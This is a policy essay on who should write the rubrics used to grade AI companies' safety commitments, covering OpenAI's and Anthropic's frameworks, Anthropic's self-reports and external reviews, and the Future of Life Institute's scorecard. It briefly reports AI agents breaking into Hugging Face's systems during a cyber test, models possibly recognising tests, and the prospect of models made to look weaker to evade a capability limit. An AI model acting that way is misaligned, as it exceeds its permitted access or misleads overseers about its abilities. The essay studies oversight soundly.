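# Who Should Write the Rubric for Grading AI Safety Commitments

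## What is graded, and what a rubric decides

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and misuse, and, in extreme cases, hold back a model they cannot make safe enough. Most of these promises are voluntary, and most came without an agreed way to check them. Grading a promise requires a rubric, which sets out the criteria, evidence rules, scoring scale and weights used to reach the grade. Two careful people using different rubrics can give the same company very different grades, so it matters who writes the rubric.

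### The promises

In July 2023 the US government obtained eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to

1. attack their own models in search of weaknesses, and let outsiders do so ("red-teaming");
2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and one another;
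3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who copies a model needs to run it;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination;
8. apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024.

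Some of this wording is firm enough to check, such as the agreement to limit access to weights "to those whose job function requires it". Other parts are much softer. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could claim to have done. The scope is awkward too. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company that trailed the field could release one model after another and owe no red-teaming. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the September version changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which covers each new flagship.

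Sixteen organisations signed the next round, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, repeats the White House eight in brief and adds a duty to publish a safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger action and what it will then do. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

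Under the Seoul commitments, each signatory sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" and from its home government "as appropriate". It may change its approach later if it gives its reasons in public. Each developer is therefore judged against criteria it defined itself.

METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twenty signatories, including four that joined later, and twelve published frameworks. (Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, before the summit.) Of the other eight signatories, six had published nothing as of late 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

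All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine contain capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. The Seoul promise also allowed signatories to define thresholds by estimates of risk or by deployment context, so these three companies did not necessarily break it. Even this simple check therefore depends on how the grader reads the word "threshold".

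### One rule taken apart

The cybersecurity rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because it has all the usual parts and OpenAI has since had to apply it.

The rule starts from a risk domain, of which OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Within each, OpenAI considers only "severe harm", which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A wave of small frauds would fall outside the framework, however likely. For cybersecurity, OpenAI then sets two thresholds and attaches duties to each.

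| Level | Threshold | What OpenAI must then do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes obstacles that now limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically | Apply strong security controls; put safeguards against misuse in place for outside release; put safeguards against a misaligned model in place for large-scale internal use; contribute to cyberdefence |
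| Critical | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks when given only a goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

Much of this leaves room for judgement. Someone has to decide what "reasonably hardened" means and how many systems count as "many". OpenAI uses test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". For a model at either level, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework doesn't put a number on that.

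The people who decide all work for or govern OpenAI. Its leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. Changes to the framework follow the same process. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

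The placement of one phrase in a table can lead two readers to opposite verdicts on the same conduct. In the column describing the risk at the High level, OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its technical safeguards could undermine its control of other risks "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The column of required safeguards contains no such condition. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity but nobody has shown that it has long-range autonomy, one reader will hold that OpenAI still owes the safeguards for internal use, because they are listed unconditionally. Another will hold that OpenAI does not owe them, because the risk they address needs both abilities.

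OpenAI first applied the Critical level in the summer of 2026. It announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that the safeguards it had since built "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had met it, and judged that the safeguards were good enough.

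An outsider trying to grade the episode would struggle to establish when the duty to halt began. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical abilities and announced on 1 September that it did, so the duty could have started on either date or somewhere between them. It is also unclear what counts as a halt. OpenAI had paused certain training runs for two weeks after a separate incident, in which its AI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. It then carried on with smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. That may well have been sensible, but the framework contains no criteria for deciding whether it satisfies the words "halt further development".

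### The choices inside a rubric

A grader has to supply those missing criteria, and two existing rubrics show how much the results can differ. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, which quote the commitments word for word and are scored separately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) instead grades the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A company without a chief risk officer loses points under Stelling and colleagues' rubric but not under Wang and colleagues', because no signatory promised the White House that it would appoint one.

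A rubric also decides what counts as evidence. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Stelling and colleagues inspected a company from the inside. Wang and colleagues accepted only what companies had deliberately published by the end of 2024. They excluded journalism, leaks and outside analysis, partly out of fairness, since companies then "control their scores by deciding what information to publish". This helps a company that wants to know where it stands, but it is also an obvious weakness. Stelling and colleagues graded the text of the frameworks, and they warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does.

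A rubric has to decide how to score a company that publishes nothing on an indicator. Wang and colleagues gave a zero both when they found inadequate evidence and when they found none. They concede that a company may keep a promise without publishing proof, and that it may have good reasons for not publishing proof about weight security. The alternative is to leave indicators without evidence out of the average. A hypothetical company might document success on 12 of 30 indicators, document failure on 3 and publish nothing about the other 15. It would score 40% if the missing indicators counted as zero and 80% if they were left out. Under the second method, it could reach 100% by withdrawing the three documents that show its failures.

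A rubric's scale and weights reflect value judgements. Wang and colleagues used a yes-or-no scale because it leaves scorers less room for subjective judgement, though they admit that it discards information. Their list has seven indicators for public reporting and two for rewarding outsiders who find flaws. If every indicator counts the same, reporting makes up 23% of the total and flaw-finding about 7%. This ratio comes from the number of separate items the graders found in each commitment, so reporting can count three and a half times as much without anyone having argued that it should.

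Finally, someone must decide which text to grade. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, four of them dated between February and May 2026. A grader who takes three months could end up grading a version that Anthropic has already replaced. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is also changing, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes most of it as dating back to 2023. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. The two documents overlap, and according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* they may define catastrophic risk differently.

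### Compliance, adequacy and outcome

Graders also differ in what they assess. A compliance verdict is about whether a developer did what it said it would do, while an adequacy verdict is about whether what it said or did is enough to keep risk acceptable. The Seoul signatories made this distinction when they agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the adequacy of a framework and, separately, the developer's adherence to it.

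Alder and Birch are two hypothetical developers. Under Alder's framework, the company "may consider outside testing, as appropriate" before each release. Its managers discuss outside testing for ten minutes, decide against it and release the model. Birch promises 30 days of outside testing before every release, and promises not to release a model if the testers find that it can carry out a cyberattack unaided. Birch is in a hurry and gives the testers 24 days. They find nothing alarming, and Birch releases its model.

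On a yes-or-no compliance indicator, Alder passes and Birch fails. A sliding scale would give Birch 80%, still below Alder. Yet Birch's model had 24 days of independent scrutiny and Alder's had none, so almost any adequacy rubric would put Birch ahead. Alder could hardly have failed on compliance, because "may consider" leaves it free to act or not. Such discretionary language is common in the real documents. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use it for significant steps such as pausing development.

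If only compliance counts, the easiest way for Birch to get a perfect score is to copy Alder's wording. An adequacy rubric that covers only the text of frameworks would let Birch promise 30 days, allow none and keep its score.

Measured outcomes, meaning what happened once the models were built and in use, mostly cannot show whether a framework is adequate for the gravest risks. If neither model plays a part in a major attack that year, Alder and Birch tie, though Alder may only have been lucky. Waiting for a harm that kills thousands to learn which framework was too weak would also defeat the purpose of having one. Smaller incidents are more useful evidence. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". That is a judgement about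 the framework's adequacy, and it leaves open whether OpenAI had complied with it, since a company can follow every line of a policy and still find it too narrow.

Three kinds of author could make these choices. A developer can write its own criteria and report on how it met them, as the signatories agreed to do in Seoul. An independent rater, such as a university team or a nonprofit, can write a rubric and publish a scorecard that compares several developers. A public authority can set the criteria in law or in an official code and send in auditors. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice do part of this.

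## The case for developers writing their own criteria

People who want developers to write their own criteria usually argue first that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests the model recently failed and which safeguards its engineers could finish soon, while an outsider has to ask for this information. Supporters also argue that AI research changes faster than outsiders can rewrite rules, and that a precise promise made too early can push safety staff into the wrong work. Many add that a company will promise more if it controls the wording.

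Anthropic is the best test of these claims. It published the first safety framework and has revised it eight times. In February 2026 it rewrote the framework almost completely, dropped its best-known promise, and explained why at length.

### When firms should write their own plans

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the standard theory of this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Under management-based regulation, the regulator requires a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and keep records showing that it follows the plan, rather than telling it which equipment to install or limiting its emissions. American food-safety rules for meat and seafood work this way. A processor identifies the points where contamination could enter, sets a limit at each one, such as a cooking temperature, and monitors it.

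Coglianese and Lazer expected this to suit an industry under two conditions. First, the firms must differ enough that no single procedure would work for all of them; otherwise the regulator could prescribe one. Second, the regulator must be unable to measure the harm cheaply; otherwise it could set a limit and leave the method to each firm.

AI clearly meets the condition about measurement, since nobody can measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. It is less clear whether AI meets the condition about variety. The dozen developers with frameworks train their models in broadly similar ways, though some let anyone download the weights and others keep them on their own servers. The speed of change may matter more than variety, because a procedure that suits every developer today could be out of date for all of them in two years.

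Under Coglianese and Lazer's theory, the regulator still has to make firms plan, check that the plans are serious and find out whether managers follow them. This is because a firm bears only part of the harm from a disaster, so it has less reason than the public to prevent one. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had no inspector to do this work. The theory is a good argument for letting developers write the substance of their criteria, but not for letting them also decide whether they have done enough.

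### The pause Anthropic promised

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required Anthropic to pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before the matching level was in place. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its models would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The next level would have required it to protect its model weights from hostile states' hackers.

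The promise to pause had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces the clause's history. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it would then have to press the US government to act. The pause was therefore always conditional, and by late 2024 the conditions for avoiding it were fairly easy to meet. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did little to correct them.

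Anthropic removed the pause commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its main argument was that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic therefore split its old commitments into what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

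Anthropic's plans for itself can differ widely from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to warn policymakers about specific threats. It recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly "SL4", a level that the research organisation RAND defined and that is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic had committed to reaching that standard itself under its old policy.

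Some clauses tied to competitors can still require a delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | No competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
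| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that its risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

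These clauses do not cover the situation Anthropic says it fears, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Neither duty to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no lead and its competitors would not all be careful. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in version 3.1 it clarified that it remains free to do so.

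### Why the person who led the revision wanted it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, thinks the old policy worked well when its ambitious goals were achievable and badly when they weren't. He doesn't present the change as a regrettable necessity.

Karnofsky's example of success is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Blocking jailbreaks on weapons questions required cooperation from research, engineering, sales and outside partners, most of whom had other priorities. Because Anthropic had publicly committed to the ASL-3 standard, staff could insist on that cooperation. Karnofsky doubts the company would have reached the same robustness without something very similar to the policy, though he is unsure the result was worth all the effort.

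The next level had the opposite effect. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state hackers within about two years except by pausing development, perhaps for years. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or they could make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not take effect. He also worries that even the ASL-3 work drew attention to weight theft and away from dull, general security improvements that would have helped against many threats.

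His most persuasive argument is about how the pause commitment affected Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If the company found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own rule would force it into a very costly slowdown. He describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. A company can more easily admit a bad result if it faces no automatic penalty for doing so.

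However, the penalty distorts the grade only because the company grades itself, so the argument equally supports keeping the penalty and having someone else do the grading. Anthropic seems to accept this in principle, since it writes in its policy that third-party governance of all leading developers is probably the best way to implement its industry recommendations.

Karnofsky's other reason for dropping the pause is that there may be a long period in which a developer can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high, despite a large randomised trial. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing alone during such a period would look alarmist and give its rivals an advantage. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't think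 anyone can specify them well enough to promise one.

### The charge of moving goalposts

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to approve of it with reservations. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. The escape clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

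They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model in breach of a famous promise would have caused a scandal, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would cause one. They also fear that companies which copied Anthropic's framework will copy the loosening but not the new reporting. They think Anthropic could easily have made further promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models.

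The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also objected that the company now promises little more than a good argument for safety, and decides for itself what counts as one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a main source for the complaint that a developer free to rewrite its criteria can loosen them just as its models come close to them.

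Anthropic's thresholds for AI that automates AI research lend this complaint some support. From March 2025, its policy had two. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher one was for a dramatic acceleration of progress. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote in its online change log (Anthropic, 2026) that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed the lower threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

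That left the ability to compress two years of past AI progress into one. Some readers thought this referred to researchers' productivity, so in version 3.1 Anthropic specified that it meant progress in what AI can do. Doubling productivity would be easier, because it would not necessarily double progress. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress would mean achieving two years' gains in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81.

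Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, settled another ambiguity. Suppose that a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly gain to 3, and that AI researchers brought it back up to 9. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, since two years at the slower pace give 3 × 3 = 9. The threshold would still not count as crossed, because the pace that anyone could observe would be no faster than before. (A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.)

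Anthropic has a sensible reason for this reading. It wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and AI that only offsets a slowdown may not lead to that. Still, three successive edits removed three easier ways for a model to cross the threshold, during months when the company's models were getting closer to it.

Other edits fit the complaint less well. In version 3.0, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered attacks with consequences "far beyond" those of COVID-19. The later wording also covers smaller disasters, those "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19, but it raises the required ability from significantly helping an expert team to substituting for one of the world's leading specialists. Whether the criterion became stricter or looser overall depends on which part a future model reaches first.

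In reply to the general charge, Karnofsky argues that people should judge each change on its merits and not presume that any loosening is dishonourable, because otherwise companies will be afraid to fix bad rules or write ambitious ones. This seems right about any single edit, but it doesn't help readers who can't see the evidence behind the edit and have to take the company's word for its merits. Anthropic does at least publish every version with a list of changes, which lets outsiders reconstruct the sequence of edits.

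### How Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic has been reporting its own failings since 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out standard methods for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, it had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin that the policy called for. The company judged that none of this had added much risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led it to test often rather than thoroughly. The rigid early promise may well have distorted safety work, as the theory predicts, but the company also relaxed a deadline after missing it.

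The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic introduced with version 3.0, makes self-grading a regular practice. It consists of dated goals that the company calls "ambitious but achievable". The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic publicly reports whether it has met them and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the original wording of each retired goal with the company's verdict, so readers can compare the two.

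The best result so far is for automated testing of safeguards. Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It compared the two on eight questions about biological weapons across three generations of its filters, for 24 comparisons in total. The automated system did better in 23 and tied in one, taking a day or two for each, while the humans took weeks or months. Anthropic wrote the test and judged the result itself, but it finished ahead of its deadline and gave figures that sceptics can dispute.

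The verdicts on other goals are less definite. Anthropic planned a small-scale trial of extreme security practices, starting with an inventory of the necessary components by 15 May 2026. Ten days before the deadline, it postponed the inventory to 30 September so that staff could focus on broader security improvements. In October it announced that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had made the inventory and gone further by building prototypes, but it had not focused on the physical security controls described in the goal.

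Anthropic also had until 1 October to check systematically that it trains its models in line with Claude's Constitution, its published account of how they should behave. According to the log Anthropic (2026) keeps with the Roadmap, it kept the Constitution current and assessed its models against it. It did less adversarial testing of its own safety arguments than intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because those checks had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. On 19 October it declared the goal "retired".

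A strict outside grader would probably have marked that goal as partly missed. Anthropic's archive includes goals the company completed, postponed or retired, but none that it calls failed. Yet anyone can reach the harsher verdict from the facts Anthropic supplied, so the archive is much better than a bare claim of success. How far it can be trusted depends on what the company left out, which outsiders can't check.

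### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. In each one, it must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

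The second report, in August 2026, is good evidence that a company can be candid about itself when its own rules don't punish it for a bad grade. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that a gap in the filters that screen for dangerous requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also sets out ways in which the company's reasoning could fail, including that its models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Zvi Mowshowitz had expected little from these reports and admitted that he was wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he called this one a moderately positive sign, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

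External reviewers are supposed to deal with that worry. Under version 3.4, they need incentives to be frank and expertise in testing for dangerous abilities. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve its choice. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report and are asked to comment within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

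These are good rules, but Anthropic rarely has to use them. A full review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, board or Trust decide whether the redactions go that far. The Trust can also request a review, though Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report. Karnofsky defends the high bar by arguing that few organisations are qualified and independent enough, and that Anthropic would have little recourse against an unfair reviewer with access to its secrets.

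In practice, Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and METR has been willing to criticize them. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and coarse to show much. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

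The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, the veto gave them less freedom than Anthropic's policy gives reviewers in a compulsory review. No compulsory review was due, so Anthropic didn't break its policy. The arrangement would therefore pass on compliance but do less well on adequacy.

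For its November review, METR had extensive access to non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with good access can therefore accept a developer's overall conclusion and still doubt how the developer applied its own criteria.

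### A yardstick that rivals would share

Much of Anthropic's case for dropping the pause is that it cannot bind its competitors or see what they are doing. Criteria that developers write jointly might help with both problems. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested using perplexity to measure where a model stands.

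Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the N pieces that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is much more precisely defined than "highly capable" or "strong argument". Two companies could measure it on the same unpublished text and get comparable numbers, as long as they corrected for the different ways their models split up words.

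Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. A model also gains ability from reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make it far better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article.

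Kaplan also warned that the measure is easy to game. Under a limit on ability, a developer would want its model to look weak, and could easily make it worse at predicting ordinary text without reducing its useful skills. Even honest developers would have a reason to shift effort into reinforcement learning, where they could add ability without it counting toward the limit, and Kaplan expected the measure to push companies in that direction.

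These objections are strong against using perplexity as the only measure and weaker against using it as one of several. A broader set of tests would be harder to game, but it would revive the arguments about which abilities to count and how to weight them. Even a perfect measure would show only that a company had reached a limit, and someone would still have to decide whether its safeguards were adequate. If the companies judged one another's safeguards, each would have a reason to be lenient with rivals that would soon be judging it.

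## The case for independent scorecards

An independent rater can judge whether a developer's promises are good enough, which a check against the developer's own criteria cannot do. OpenAI would still comply with its own safety framework if its leaders overruled its Safety Advisory Group, because the framework gives them that power. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) considered this a weakness and recommended that OpenAI remove the power. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a scorecard of the leading AI companies twice a year.

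A scorecard also lets reviewers ask every company the same questions and repeat them later. Of the index's 37 indicators, 35 come from the previous edition, so a company that loosens its policies can score lower than it did before. In the latest edition, the reviewers criticised four companies, including Anthropic, for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

A rater who compares companies can also answer the argument that a stricter commitment would be impractical by pointing to a rival that has already made it. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve frameworks and found that Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios of how their models could lead to a catastrophe, and that only Anthropic had documented a position similar to an executive risk officer. A developer that grades itself has little reason to look for such examples.

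A rater can't compel companies to act, so much depends on whether they care about their grades. The evidence that they do is thin. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older scorecard, which covers how telecommunications and technology companies treat their users' rights. Kogen interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and found that the scorecard gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. This is only indirect evidence about companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He added that more than half of the companies now answer it, after little interest at first. But Tegmark is not a neutral judge of his own institute's survey,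 and xAI, which had answered it for the previous edition, ignored the latest one.

The idea of grading safety frameworks predates most of the frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, GovAI, 2024) proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. It suggested applying the rubric through a survey, an audit or a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, see one another's reasons and then revise their grades, but it didn't grade any companies. Stelling and colleagues later objected that broad criteria such as "robustness" leave open which practices would satisfy them. The teams that have since produced grades dealt with this problem in very different ways.

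### A panel that gives letter grades

The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on the judgement of experts. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff chose nine companies, mainly for the strength of their models and their continued investment, including at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. They sorted the indicators into six domains. Risk assessment covers companies' tests of their current models, and current harms covers benchmark scores, known incidents and military use. Safety frameworks covers published policies, and existential safety covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Governance covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers, and information sharing covers what it tells the public and governments.

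For each indicator, the staff compiled evidence on every company up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey they sent out in April. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The survey can reveal facts that a company is unlikely to advertise. OpenAI, for example, answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The institute also asked companies about their financial and governance ties to the outside testers they use, which helps reviewers tell independent testing from paid consultancy.

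Seven reviewers then read the evidence. Most are professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter grade per domain. The institute supplied written standards to keep the grades consistent. In the current harms domain, for instance, an A means "no meaningful safety failures", while an F means widespread failures with minimal or ineffective safeguards.

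The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a risk assessment grade mostly on outside testing while another gave more weight to how thoroughly the company tests its own models. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

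| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
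| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

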